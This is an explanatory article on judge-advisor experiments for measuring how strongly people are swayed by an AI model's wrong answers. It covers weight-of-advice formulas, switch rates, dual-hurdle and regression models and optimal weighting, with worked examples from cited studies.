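# Measuring how persuasive AI errors are with judge-advisor experiments

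## How advice-taking experiments work

A judge-advisor experiment is a laboratory method for measuring how far advice changes a person's answer to a question. The person answers, receives advice and answers again, and the researcher compares the two answers. Psychologists developed the method in the 1990s to study how people use each other's advice. Researchers have since put AI systems in the advisor's place. The method can then measure how strongly an AI model's wrong answers pull people toward error, which an ordinary accuracy test does not measure.

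### One trial, step by step

Suppose a participant looks at a photograph of a jar of coins and estimates how many coins it holds. Researchers call this participant the judge, because the participant alone makes the final decision. The judge's first estimate, say 100, is the initial answer. The experimenter may also ask how sure the judge is of that number, and the reply is the judge's initial confidence.

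Next, the judge gets advice from the advisor, here an AI model that has processed the same photograph. The model answers 200. If the judge sees only that number, the advice is a bare answer. The model could also give reasons, such as a count of the coins in each layer, and it could say it is 95% certain or simply write without hedging. Stated confidence is how sure the advisor says it is or sounds. With both numbers on the screen, the judge types a final answer of 130.

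A gap of 100 coins separated the initial answer from the advice, and the judge crossed 30 of them. The weight of advice, or WOA, expresses that movement as a fraction:

WOA = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer) = (130 − 100) / (200 − 100) = 0.3

A judge who ignores the advice scores 0, one who adopts it outright scores 1, and one who settles halfway scores 0.5. (If the advice happens to match the initial answer, the formula divides by zero and gives no score.)

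The formula does not include the true number of coins. If the jar holds 90, the judge was off by 10 before the advice and is off by 40 after it. This is overreliance, or following advice when keeping one's own answer would have been at least as good. If the jar holds 190, the WOA is still 0.3, but the advice has moved the judge closer to the truth. Experimenters who want to measure how errors affect people therefore have to score true and false advice separately. The advisor's truth advantage is its score for true advice minus its score for false advice, so it is zero when the advisor is equally persuasive whether right or wrong. If judges give a model's correct answers an average weight of 0.5 and its wrong answers 0.3, its truth advantage is 0.2.

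The wrong answer can be a natural error or an assigned one. The model makes a natural error while trying to answer correctly, for example by miscounting the coins. The experimenter chooses an assigned error and tells the model to defend it.

Multiple-choice questions need a different score, since there is no distance between option B and option D. Researchers take the trials in which judge and advisor initially disagree and compute the share in which the judge adopts the advisor's answer, called the switch rate. Fifteen switches in 50 disagreements give a switch rate of 0.3. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that the simpler method of counting how often judges end up agreeing with the advisor mixes judges who followed the advisor with judges who already held the same view.

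### Where the procedure came from

Sniezek and Buckley (1995) introduced the judge-advisor arrangement in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. Harvey and Fischer (1997) introduced the weight of advice (WOA) in *Taking advice*. They asked people to estimate how many cattle in Britain a virus had infected from a map on which the size of a coloured area showed the extent of the outbreak and the colour showed how dangerous the virus was. Participants practised with feedback, some for much longer than others, and then worked without it and received what they believed were other people's estimates. WOA mostly stayed between 0.2 and 0.3.

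That study suggests that WOA does not measure belief alone. Even well-trained judges took some advice from novices, and Harvey and Fischer concluded that people are reluctant to reject offered help completely. Experienced judges also took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments, apparently to share responsibility for any mistake. Someone may therefore move a little toward a wrong answer out of politeness or caution, without being convinced.

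*Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) described the general pattern as egocentric discounting, the tendency to give another person's opinion less weight than one's own, and the field still uses the term. Yaniv's later experiment in *Receiving Other People's Advice* (2004) is a good example of the standard form. Thirty undergraduates estimated the dates of 15 historical events. In a second round, they saw each question again with their own earlier answer and an estimate that the computer had drawn at random from those of 50 other students, and they gave a final answer. When asked when the Suez Canal opened, for example, a judge might see "1905" as the previous estimate and "1830" as the estimate of "advisor K". The judges did not learn the correct answers during the experiment, and they earned a small bonus for each final answer that was more accurate than average.

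Most questions in these experiments ask for a number, so that researchers can measure how far a participant's answer moves after advice. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* lists examples including the prices of backpacks, the salaries of business school graduates and a person's weight judged from a photograph. Other studies have used business forecasts and the risk that a patient has cancer.

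### The usual result

People take advice, but less than would serve them best. The largest summary, *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022, *Current Psychology*), pooled 346 effect sizes from 129 independent datasets in 53 articles, with 17,296 participants. The average weight of advice (WOA) was 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42).

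That narrow interval describes only the average. Individual results varied widely, and sampling error accounted for well under 1% of the variance. The rest came from real differences, somewhat more between conditions within the same dataset than between studies. The variances that Bailey and colleagues report imply a standard deviation of about 0.16, so a WOA of 0.25 or 0.55 in a single experiment is not unusual. The true average may be a little lower than 0.39, since their checks found signs that studies with low WOAs were missing from the published record.

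The figure of 0.39 counts as a discount because the usual benchmark is 0.5. When judge and advisor are equally good and make independent mistakes, the midpoint between their answers tends to be more accurate than either answer alone. Yaniv's students had an average WOA of only 0.27, although their advisors were on the whole slightly more accurate than they were. Even this limited use of advice reduced their average error from 56 years to 45. Morin and colleagues (2021), in *Social information use and social information waste*, reviewed five kinds of experimental task, including this one, and counted at least 45 studies in which people clearly gave others' information too little weight.

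How an advisor is described affects how far people follow the advice. In the meta-analysis, people moved 32% of the way toward advisors whose description suggested low quality, 37% toward neutral ones and 48% toward those whose description suggested high quality. The participants' age, gender and national culture did not predict how far they moved.

People also tend to discount advice from algorithms, though by varying amounts. The studies that Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022) reviewed in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* mostly put the weight of algorithmic advice between 0.25 and 0.45, and a group of national security professionals gave it as little as 0.15. In their own experiment, they asked British general practitioners to estimate the risk of colorectal cancer in hypothetical patients, then showed them the output of a validated risk calculator. On average, the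 doctors gave the calculator the same weight as their own judgment. Most earlier studies had tested students on questions of no consequence, and the doctors' behaviour is a reason not to assume that 0.39 applies to all people and tasks.

### Why people discount advice

Yaniv argues that judges discount advice because they know the reasons behind their own answer and usually know nothing about the advisor's reasons, so their own answer seems better supported. In his data, the better-informed half of the students gave advice a weight of 0.20 and the other half gave it 0.33, as one would expect if people who can recall more supporting knowledge stay closer to their own answers. He thought vanity alone was a poor explanation, because vain people would not adjust the weight so sensibly to how much they knew.

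Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018) tested this account in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*. Participants estimated life expectancy in eight countries and then saw each of their answers next to another person's. On one or two questions, the experimenters falsified the labels. They presented the participant's own estimate as the other person's, and a number the participant had never given for that country as the participant's own. Most people did not notice. If people favoured their own estimates because they remembered their reasons, they should have leaned toward the number they had really produced, giving a WOA above 0.5. Instead, the label "yours" was enough to make them favour a number they had no reasons for. WOA was 0.39 in the first experiment and 0.26 in a second that controlled for the familiarity of the numbers, compared with 0.23 and 0.20 on the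 unaltered questions.

People might still invent reasons for whatever they believe they said. To check, Trouche and colleagues told another group to answer as fast as possible, and discounting did not shrink. This test is limited because the instruction cut the average response time only from 6.3 seconds to 5.4, which leaves time to think of a reason.

Two other explanations also fail to account for everything. Anchoring, the tendency to adjust too little from a starting number, normally fades quickly, but discounting persists through several intervening tasks. People do have inflated self-regard, but when Soll and Mannes, whose work Trouche and colleagues discuss, accounted for how highly judges rated themselves, the discounting remained. Trouche and colleagues prefer an evolutionary account. Other people's interests rarely match our own, so we benefit from distrusting what they tell us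 until we have some sign that they are competent and honest.

The Oxford thesis chapter *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* provides some support for that view. Participants dated events with help from two advisors whose advice a computer generated in exactly the same way. The experimenter described one as always giving the best advice it could and warned that the other might sometimes mislead. Even when participants rated the advice as honest, they gave it a weight of 0.67 if it came from the first advisor and 0.48 if it came from the second. The experiment had only 17 usable participants, though it repeated an earlier one and got the same result. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* (Wang and Du, 2018) combines the two explanations, attributing discounting to confidence in one's first answer together with little trust in the advice.

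More than one of these explanations can be true, and they affect what we should expect from an AI advisor. A chatbot normally gives its reasons, which removes much of the asymmetry that Yaniv describes. It also presents itself as a helper. In *Advice taking vs combining opinions*, Milyavsky and Gvili found across six experiments with 3,411 people that participants gave the same estimates more weight when they were called advice than when they were called opinions. Many users also ask a chatbot before they have formed any view. In an experiment described in *Decision-making for a social world*, people who saw others' estimates without first making their own weighed them without the usual bias toward themselves. People will therefore probably give a fluent model's advice more weight than they give, on average, to bare numbers from strangers. Requiring an initial answer may also make judges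 more resistant to advice than ordinary users are.

### Why the method matters for AI

Developers train language models partly on human judgments. People rate or compare a model's outputs, and training makes the kind of output they prefer more likely. Human judges also help to check finished models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that researches the risks of advanced AI, treats the weaknesses of these raters as a research problem. *Cognitive Science*, one part of AISI's research agenda, lists limited attention, cognitive biases and flawed reasoning among the sources of systematic error in the training signal. It concentrates on cases where the model knows more about the task than the rater does.

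In that case, the ratings can reward wrong answers. Raters mark down the wrong answers they recognize, which makes the model less likely to produce similar ones, but they mark up the wrong answers that convince them. Over many rounds, this would remove the errors people can catch and leave, or even reinforce, the ones they cannot. Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that raters often prefer confident-sounding responses whether or not they are correct, and they argue that mistakes become harder to detect as models grow more capable.

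AISI also considers raters who have AI assistants. It asks whether people ignore the help or follow it "slavishly", compared with the best they could do given the assistant's accuracy. This is a question about overreliance, and a judge-advisor experiment is one natural way to answer it, though AISI does not prescribe a method in its agenda.

A more accurate model can still do more damage to people's judgment, because the damage depends on both how often the model is wrong and how far people follow it when it is wrong. Suppose raters would answer 1,000 questions correctly on their own. One model errs on 100 of them, and raters adopt its answer in 20% of those cases, so they end up with 20 wrong answers. A second model errs on only 40, but its errors are so plausible that raters adopt 75% of them and end up with 30 wrong answers.

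The older experiments contain a little evidence on the second quantity. In the last of his 2004 studies, Yaniv created the advice by adding a fixed number of years to each judge's initial answer or subtracting it, so that half the advice pointed toward the truth and half away from it. Averaged over three distances, the better-informed judges gave the helpful advice a weight of about 0.31 and the unhelpful advice 0.23. The less informed judges gave them 0.37 and 0.32. Both groups therefore favored the helpful advice only slightly, and they still moved roughly a quarter of the way toward the unhelpful advice, even though it was just a number with no supporting argument. Across the field, Bailey and colleagues could establish how accurate the advice had been for only 35% of their effect sizes.

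## Calculating how far a person moved toward the advice

To calculate WOA, a researcher has to ask for an answer before giving the advice. Measuring only how close people end up to the model's answer would take less work but, like counting agreements on multiple-choice questions, wouldn't distinguish people who moved toward the advice from people who mostly agreed with it already. Suppose a model advises 200 coins and two judges both finish at 190. One started at 188, so she covered 2 of the 12 coins between her answer and the model's, a WOA of 0.17. The other started at 100 and covered 90 of the 100 coins, a WOA of 0.9.

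Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2018) used both measures in an early study, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, which asked people to predict apartment prices with a statistical model's help. In their first experiment, they took a small gap between a person's prediction and the model's as a sign that the person trusted the model, but it could equally mean that the person would have predicted a similar price without it. A later experiment asked people for a prediction before showing them the model's, which let the researchers compute WOA. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, used the same order with a language model, and their data include an example of how the formula can go wrong.

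### When the advice is close to the initial answer

Bo and colleagues showed people photographs of jars of beans, asked how many beans there were, gave them an answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o and asked again. One participant first estimated 600. The model's answer was 544, and the participant's final estimate was 4,480:

WOA = (4,480 − 600) / (544 − 600) = 3,880 / (−56) ≈ −69.3

The participant may have meant to type 448, but that would still have given a WOA of 2.7. The formula divides by the difference between the advice and the initial answer, so the closer the two are, the more it magnifies any change, including typing errors and second thoughts unrelated to the advice. The same final estimate would have scored −3,880 if the advice had been 599, and it would have had no score if the advice had been 600, because the denominator would have been zero.

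One such trial can make an average misleading. If 99 other judges each had a WOA of 0.4, adding this judge would bring the average for all 100 to −0.3, and it would look as if people had generally moved away from the advice.

Researchers therefore remove or adjust extreme scores before averaging, and the method they choose can change the result. For example, five trials with WOAs of 0, 0, 0.5, 1 and −69.3 have a mean of −13.6. Dropping the extreme value gives a mean of 0.38, while changing scores below 0 to 0 and scores above 1 to 1 gives 0.3. The median is 0.

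Bo and colleagues dropped every WOA with a magnitude above 5. When they classified who had relied on the model, they also left out trials in which the advice was within about 10% of the initial estimate, because someone who guessed 700 might regard advice of 750 as the same answer. This second exclusion is reasonable, but it tends to raise the average WOA, because people mostly keep their answer when the advice is close to it. If 20 of 100 trials have close advice and an average WOA of 0.1, and the other 80 average 0.4, excluding the 20 raises the overall average from 0.34 to 0.4 without any change in behavior.

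Truncating, which means turning negative scores into 0 and scores above 1 into 1, keeps all the trials but can make advice seem influential when it wasn't. For example, judges who ignore the advice might not remember their first answer exactly, so their second answer lands 10 coins higher or lower at random. If the advice is 50 coins from their first answer, half of them score 0.2 and half score −0.2, so the true average is 0. Truncation turns the negative scores into 0, which raises the average to 0.1. If the advice is 200 coins away, truncation raises the average to only 0.025. If the false advice happened to be closer to people's first answers than the true advice, truncation would therefore make the false advice seem slightly more persuasive, even though these judges ignored both.

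Medians resist outliers, but they can jump when scores cluster at the ends of the scale. If six of ten judges ignore the advice and four adopt it, the median is 0. If two of the six adopt it instead, the median is 1, while the average rises only from 0.4 to 0.6. Any of these repairs can be reasonable, but a researcher should choose one before seeing the data and check whether the conclusion holds under another.

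### Ignoring, adopting and compromising

Even a clean average can hide what people did. Soll and Larrick (2009) noted that WOAs typically form three clusters: people who keep their own answer, people who take the advisor's, and people who settle in between. In the jar experiment, about 20% of the trials that Bo and colleagues analysed showed no real movement toward the model's number, about 33% showed movement all or almost all of the way to it, and 47% fell between. The share of trials that count as "reliance" is 80% if reliance means any movement, 61% if it means more than half the distance, and 33% if it means practically all of it.

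An average WOA of 0.4 could mean that every judge moved 40% of the way toward the advice, or that four in ten judges copied it and the rest were unaffected. The difference is important when the advice is wrong, for example when someone is checking a drug dose.

Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, present a model that separates these behaviours. They call it a dual-hurdle model, and it divides a judge's response into two stages. In the first, the judge declines the advice (WOA = 0), adopts it (WOA = 1) or decides to compromise. The probabilities are:

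P(decline) = e^a / (1 + e^a + e^b)

P(adopt) = e^b / (1 + e^a + e^b)

P(compromise) = 1 / (1 + e^a + e^b)

Here a and b are sums of factors that might affect the choice, such as how far the advice is from the judge's own answer. Each factor is multiplied by a coefficient that the researcher estimates from the data. A larger a makes declining more likely, and a larger b makes adopting more likely.

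The second stage applies only to judges who compromise. Their WOA lies strictly between 0 and 1, and the model describes it with a beta distribution, a flexible curve over that range. Its average is μ = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)), where m is another sum of predictors, and a further parameter sets how tightly the scores gather around μ. The average WOA across everyone is then:

average WOA = P(adopt) + P(compromise) × μ

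Suppose a = 0, b = −0.69 and m = 0. Then 40% of judges decline the advice, 20% adopt it, and 40% compromise, moving halfway on average. The overall WOA is 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4. A second group in which 20% decline, nobody adopts and 80% go halfway has the same average WOA, but the dual-hurdle model distinguishes the two groups. If the predictors include whether the advice is true, researchers can also see whether judges are less likely to copy a false answer, or just as likely to copy it but move less toward it when they compromise. The model requires scores between 0 and 1, so researchers still have to drop or truncate scores outside that range.

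Logg and colleagues reported in 2019 that people gave advice more weight when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a person. Himmelstein and Budescu reanalysed those data with the stages separated and traced the effect to the first stage. People were more likely to adopt an answer whole if it came from an algorithm, but those who compromised moved no further toward an algorithm's answer than toward a person's.

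The largest application of the dual-hurdle model so far is a meta-analysis, *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, which Helmer, Ventura and colleagues presented at a psychology conference in March 2026. They fitted the model to more than 100,000 observations from 49 judge-advisor studies. Compromise was the most common response overall, and full adoption was fairly rare. Responses varied a great deal between studies and between participants, and in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised. In the jar experiment, by contrast, participants adopted the advisor's number in about a third of the trials. That is only one experiment, and GPT-4o gave explanations along with its numbers, so the difference may not come from the advisor being an AI. Even so, the result is a reason to count outright adoptions separately in any study of a model's errors.

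### How the size of the disagreement affects the score

A useful measure should show whether small or absurd errors do more damage, but WOA can rank them in the wrong order. The best evidence comes from *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015), which reports six experiments with 344 participants in total.

In the first experiment, 27 students estimated the distance by air between 60 pairs of European Union capitals. They believed their advisor was a previous participant who had ranked 7th out of 100, but a computer created the advice by raising or lowering the student's own initial estimate by between 5% and 75%, in steps of 5%. Schultze and colleagues could choose exactly how far each piece of advice was from the student's estimate. Later experiments replaced the distances with the calories in foods or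 the dates of events in German history, added a weaker advisor ranked 78th, and extended the range to 150%.

Yaniv had sorted his advice into near, intermediate and far, and found that people gave near advice the most weight. Schultze and colleagues used finer steps and found that WOA rose steeply with distance, then declined slowly. In their first experiment, students ignored the closest advice about 80% of the time, apparently because they considered it the same as their own answer. In the combined data from all six experiments, WOA peaked when the advice was about 64% away from the initial estimate. The rise was clear in every experiment, but the decline was weaker and was statistically significant in only three of the six and not in the combined data.

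The number of kilometres or calories that people moved, on the other hand, kept growing with the distance of the advice. The combined estimates imply a WOA of roughly 0.32 at the peak and 0.27 for advice 150% away. Consider a judge whose initial estimate is 1,000 km:

| Advice | Distance from initial answer | Approximate WOA | Approximate movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,640 km | 64% | 0.32 | 200 km |
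| 2,500 km | 150% | 0.27 | 400 km |

If 1,000 km was correct, the larger error has the lower WOA but leaves the judge about twice as far from the truth. An evaluation that reported only WOA would rate the larger error as less persuasive, which is correct for the fraction moved but misleading about the harm. Researchers should report the movement in the original units, or the error it adds, alongside WOA. *The Effect of Distance and External Cues on Advice Taking* reports the same difference between the two measures, with a curved pattern for WOA and a steady increase for the distance moved.

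This growth may not continue indefinitely. Schultze and colleagues did not test advice more than 150% away, and in their last experiment the increase was already slowing. Their advisors also gave only numbers, without explanations. The researchers suggest that when an advisor can explain an estimate, the quality of the explanation may matter more than the estimate's distance from the judge's own. Language models nearly always explain their answers, so their far-off answers may lose less weight than these curves imply.

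In the same experiments, close advice rarely changed people's estimates but made them more confident, an effect WOA doesn't measure. In the first experiment, this gain disappeared once the advice was about 35 to 40% away. A judge who is already wrong and hears a similar wrong answer from a model may therefore score 0 on WOA yet become surer of her mistake. In *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* (2022), Soll, Palley and Rader make a related distinction between revising a best guess and revising the range of values one considers likely. They argue that studying only the first gives too narrow a picture of what it means to heed advice. An experimenter can measure both kinds of revision by asking for confidence as well as an estimate before and after the advice.

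### Replacing the ratio with a regression

The troubles with small gaps all come from dividing by the distance between the advice and the initial answer. Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena of information sampling*, avoid the division by estimating the weight from all the trials together. A conference poster by Rebholz (2023) gives the basic equation:

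F = ω × A + (1 − ω) × I + ε

F is the final answer, A the advice and I the initial answer. The weight ω plays the role of WOA, and ε is the part of the final answer that the equation does not explain, such as a typing error. The weight can differ from trial to trial:

ω = β₀ + α(person) + α(question) + β₁ × X

β₀ is the average weight. The two α terms allow some people to follow advice more than others and some questions to invite more advice-taking than others. X is anything the experimenter wants to test. If X is 1 for true advice and 0 for false, β₁ is an estimate of the truth advantage, and it comes with a margin of error that takes account of differences among people and questions.

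The regression is less distorted by trials like the one in which a participant jumped from 600 to 4,480. Suppose that 99 other judges received advice 200 beans away and moved 80 beans toward it, so that each has a WOA of 0.4. The average of the ratios is −0.3, as before, but a simple version of the regression, without the adjustments for people and questions, gives a weight of 0.34. The unusual trial lowers the estimate only a little because advice just 56 beans away carries little information about how far people follow advice. A trial in which the advice matches the initial answer adds nothing to the estimate of ω and doesn't require dividing by zero.

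The equation also extends to several pieces of advice, each with its own weight. In his doctoral dissertation, Rebholz (2023) notes that when advice arrives in sequence, the traditional approach requires either a new answer after every piece or the assumption that all pieces count equally. Regression requires neither, which could help with a chatbot that makes more than one suggestion in a conversation. Researchers have also begun to use the method outside advice-taking. *Time for an update* (Schreiner et al., 2024) applies it to how people revise their beliefs in response to ambiguous scientific evidence.

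A regression weight is still an average and does not separate people who copy the advice from people who compromise, so the choice between regression and the dual-hurdle model can affect the conclusion. When the Rebholz team reanalysed one of Logg's experiments, laypeople gave more weight to algorithmic advice than to human advice, while experts weighted both equally. Himmelstein and Budescu, using data from the same paper, found that both experts and laypeople were more likely to adopt an algorithm's answer outright than a human's. The average weight can stay the same while more people adopt the advice outright, if the others become more resistant to it. For a study of an AI's errors, it therefore makes sense to use regression to estimate the overall size of the effect and the dual-hurdle model to estimate how many people adopted the wrong answer outright.

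### Questions with two possible answers

Many tests of AI persuasion use questions with only two options, where the simplest measure is the switch rate. When judge and advisor disagree, exactly one of them is right, so the switch rate for false advice comes only from judges who started with the correct answer, and the rate for true advice comes only from judges who started with the wrong one. These groups may differ in what they know and how sure they are, so the gap between their switch rates can't be attributed solely to whether the advice was true.

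A switch rate also doesn't count people who become less sure of their answer but keep it. Jones, Wong and colleagues therefore also measure confidence change in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). They place each answer on a scale from −100 (certain of the opposite answer) to +100 (certain of the advisor's answer). They subtract the position before the conversation from the position after it and divide by two, so the largest possible change is 100 points.

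For example, two judges, Anna and Ben, might both choose A at first while the advisor argues for B. Anna starts 20% confident in A and ends 76% confident in B. She goes from −20 to +76, and her confidence change is half that difference, or 48 points. Ben starts 95% confident in A and ends 40% confident in A. He goes from −95 to −40, a confidence change of 27.5 points. The switch rate would count Anna as persuaded and Ben as unmoved.

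A third measure, the log-odds shift, treats the advice as evidence and expresses how strong the judge took it to be. It requires probabilities. On the scale that Jones and colleagues use, a confidence of 0 means the judge is entirely unsure, which corresponds to a 50% chance for each answer. If c is the judge's confidence in her own answer, written as a number from 0 to 1, the probability she gives to the other answer is (1 − c)/2. The odds of an answer are its probability divided by the probability that it is wrong, and the shift is:

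log-odds shift = ln(odds of the advisor's answer afterwards) − ln(odds of the advisor's answer before)

Anna's probability for B rises from 0.4 to 0.88, which multiplies the odds by 11 and gives a log-odds shift of 2.4. Ben's rises from 0.025 to 0.3, which multiplies the odds by almost 17 and gives a shift of 2.8. By this measure, the advice had more effect on Ben, because it takes stronger evidence to move someone who is nearly certain. By confidence change, it had more effect on Anna. Neither ranking is correct in general, because confidence change measures how much the judge's stated view changed, while the log-odds shift measures how much evidential force she gave the message.

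The log-odds shift has a problem similar to the small-gap problem, because log-odds are infinite at a probability of 0 or 1. An experimenter therefore has to cap answers at the ends of the slider, and the choice of cap affects the result. If someone falls from complete certainty to 50%, the shift is 4.6 with a cap at 99% and 6.9 with a cap at 99.9%. Logistic regression, a common way to analyse switch rates, also produces coefficients in log-odds, but those describe the odds that a judge switches, not a change in one judge's belief.

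Finally, some people would switch without being persuaded, because a judge who is guessing may choose A the first time and B the second. Jones and colleagues therefore compare the switch rate with a chance baseline of (1 − c)/2, where c is again the initial confidence. A judge with c = 0.2 has a baseline of (1 − 0.2)/2 = 0.4, so we should expect a switch 40% of the time even if the advice has no effect. For a judge with c = 0.95, the baseline is (1 − 0.95)/2 = 0.025, or 2.5%. If half the judges in each group adopt a model's wrong answer, the two switch rates are the same, but the advice accounts for about 10 percentage points among the unsure judges and 47.5 among the confident ones.

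The baseline rests on the assumption that judges answer afresh each time, choosing each option as often as their confidence implies. People remember their first answer and often repeat it, so they probably switch without advice less often than the baseline rate, which makes the test stricter. The formula also depends on how people read the confidence scale. Someone who takes it to mean the chance of being right will mark a pure guess as 50%, and the formula will then give a baseline of 25% instead of the correct 50%. A control group that answers twice without advice would show how often people actually switch.

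## Telling harmful reliance from reasonable reliance

Suppose a model estimates that a jar holds 145 coins when it really holds 100, and a judge who first answered 95 changes her answer to 135. Her WOA is 0.8, and her error has grown from 5 coins to 35. The larger error doesn't by itself show that she was careless or manipulated. If the model usually counts coins much better than she does, moving 80% of the way toward its answers could be her best policy, even though it made her answer worse for this jar. Before saying that people rely too much on a model's errors, we need a standard for how far they should follow its answers in general.

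### The best weight for two estimates

Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, give such a standard for numerical questions. They assume that the judge's and the advisor's estimates are unbiased, so that neither runs high or low on average, and that their errors are independent, so that one error tells us nothing about the other. If the judge gives the advice a weight of ω, her final error is a mixture of the two:

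final error = (1 − ω) × judge's error + ω × advisor's error

The variance of an unbiased estimate is its average squared error over many questions. For the mixture, it is:

V = (1 − ω)² × σ(judge)² + ω² × σ(advisor)²

Here the two σ terms are the standard deviations of the errors, or roughly how far off each party usually is. Following the advice more closely shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. V is smallest where its slope is zero:

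−2(1 − ω) × σ(judge)² + 2ω × σ(advisor)² = 0

Solving for ω gives the best weight:

ω = σ(judge)² / (σ(judge)² + σ(advisor)²)

The judge should therefore weight the advice by her own error variance divided by the sum of both variances. If the two are equally accurate, the weight is 0.5, the usual benchmark in advice-taking research. If the standard deviation is 30 coins for the judge's errors and 15 for the model's, the weight is 900 / (900 + 225) = 0.8. Her typical error then falls from 30 coins to 13.4, which is lower than if she copied the model (15) or took the midpoint (16.8).

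The formula uses only the two parties' general accuracy, because the judge doesn't know how wrong the model is about the jar in front of her. If the model's errors follow a bell curve, it is off by 45 coins or more on only about one question in 370. But the judge sees only that the model's answer is 50 coins from her own, and a gap of at least that size occurs on about one question in seven. Even with the best possible weight, her final answer will be further from the truth than her first on one question in four.

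A judge who gave the model a weight of only 0.3 would have made a final estimate of 110 for this jar and lost much less accuracy. Over many jars, though, her typical error would be 21.5 coins instead of 13.4. A low WOA on a model's errors can result from caution that harms people's accuracy more than the errors do.

Even with the formula, a judge should discount a particular answer that shows signs of being wrong. With bell-shaped errors, the best weight is the same however far apart the two answers are, but some advisors are usually close and occasionally wildly wrong. If such an advisor's estimate for a small jar is 10,000 coins, a sensible judge gives it almost no weight.

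### Misjudging who is more accurate

People rarely know either standard deviation, so they have to guess how good the advisor is. Soll and Larrick studied this problem in *Strategies for revising judgment* (2009) with the PAR model, which compares averaging the two estimates with choosing the one that seems better. The letters stand for the probability that the judge detects who is more accurate (P), the difference in ability (A) and the redundancy of the two estimates, meaning how much information they share (R).

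Choosing is risky because the judge may pick the worse source. In the coin example, averaging gives a typical error of 16.8, while choosing gives 15 if the judge picks the model and 30 if she picks herself. Choosing beats averaging only if she picks the better source more than about 88% of the time. Soll and Larrick concluded that averaging is usually better unless the difference in ability is large and easy to see. In their four experiments, people chose one answer in nearly half the trials and averaged in only about a fifth. Frequent averagers mostly did better than frequent choosers.

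In the remaining trials, people gave the two answers unequal weights, a strategy the PAR model leaves out. Bednarik and Schultze added it and asked how well it works when the judge misjudges the advisor. They write m for the advisor's error variance divided by the judge's, and p for the factor by which the judge gets that ratio wrong. A judge who does her best with what she believes gives the advice a weight of 1 / (1 + pm). In the coin example, m is 0.25:

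| Judge's view of her relative accuracy | Weight on advice | Typical error if she weights | If she averages | If she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (p = 1) | 0.80 | 13.4 | 16.8 | 15 |
| Three times too favourable (p = 3) | 0.57 | 15.5 | 16.8 | 15 |
| Five times too favourable (p = 5) | 0.44 | 18.0 | 16.8 | 30 |

Weighting can work well even when the judge is fairly wrong about relative accuracy. For example, if her typical error is 50% larger than the advisor's, weighting beats averaging even when she misjudges the ratio of their error variances by 50% in either direction. Averaging is safer when the two are close in ability or the difference is hard to detect.

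In a test of AI errors, a model's wrong answer could therefore get a WOA of 0.8 from one judge and 0.44 from another, even though neither noticed anything wrong with it. The second judge underrates the model and will discount its correct answers just as much.

### When judge and advisor make the same mistakes

Combining estimates works because errors in opposite directions cancel. Yaniv et al. (2012) describe an estimate as the truth plus a random error plus a constant bias, and averaging reduces only the random part. If the judge and the model are estimating the number of coins in a jar and both tend to miss those hidden in the middle, any weighted average of their answers will also tend to be too low.

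The random errors may also go together, for instance when a blurred photograph misleads both parties. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the best weight becomes:

ω = (σ(judge)² − ρ × σ(judge) × σ(advisor)) / (σ(judge)² + σ(advisor)² − 2ρ × σ(judge) × σ(advisor))

With standard deviations of 30 for the judge and 15 for the model, and a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the best weight on the model's estimate is 675 / 675 = 1. The judge should copy the model because her own estimate adds nothing. When the two are equally accurate, the best weight stays at 0.5, but averaging helps less than it would if their errors were independent. If both have a standard deviation of 30, averaging cuts the typical error to 21.2 with independent errors, but only to 26 with a correlation of 0.5.

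The measurement also misses errors that the judge and the model share. Language models learn largely from human writing and can repeat popular misconceptions. When a judge already holds the same misconception, the model confirms her mistake, but there is no WOA or switch to record.

### Sorting decisions into good and bad

On multiple-choice questions, researchers usually classify each decision by its outcome, but their methods differ. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of people working with AI advice and found three approaches. Ten studies considered only the advice and the final answer, so they counted a wrong final answer after wrong advice as overreliance even if the person had given that answer from the start. Another ten followed a 2023 proposal by Schemmer and colleagues and counted only cases in which the person and the AI initially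 disagreed. Two labelled every combination of first answer, advice and final answer as beneficial or detrimental. For measuring persuasion, it makes sense to count only initial disagreements, as the switch rate does.

Bo and colleagues applied this approach to a language model. They sorted each disagreement into one of four outcomes:

| | Following the advice would improve the answer | Following it would not |
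|---|---|---|
| **Judge follows the advice** | Positive LLM reliance (PL) | Negative LLM reliance (NL) |
| **Judge keeps her own answer** | Negative self-reliance (NS) | Positive self-reliance (PS) |

LLM stands for large language model. NL is overreliance, and NS is underreliance, or ignoring advice that would have helped. They then computed three ratios from the number of trials in each cell:

relative LLM reliance (RLR) = PL / (PL + NS)

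relative self-reliance (RSR) = PS / (PS + NL)

appropriate reliance ratio (ARR) = RLR / (1 − RSR)

On multiple-choice questions, RLR is the switch rate for correct advice, and 1 − RSR is the switch rate for wrong advice. An ARR of 1 means people follow the model equally often whether it is right or wrong, and higher values mean they follow it more often when it is right.

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju's *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses almost the same formulas, but applies them only when either the person or the AI is right. Bo and colleagues also include cases in which both are wrong in different ways, and they count a switch from one wrong answer to another as overreliance. Such a switch shows that the model persuaded someone, but it doesn't replace a correct answer with a wrong one, so a study of harm should report it separately.

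### An experiment with right and wrong advice

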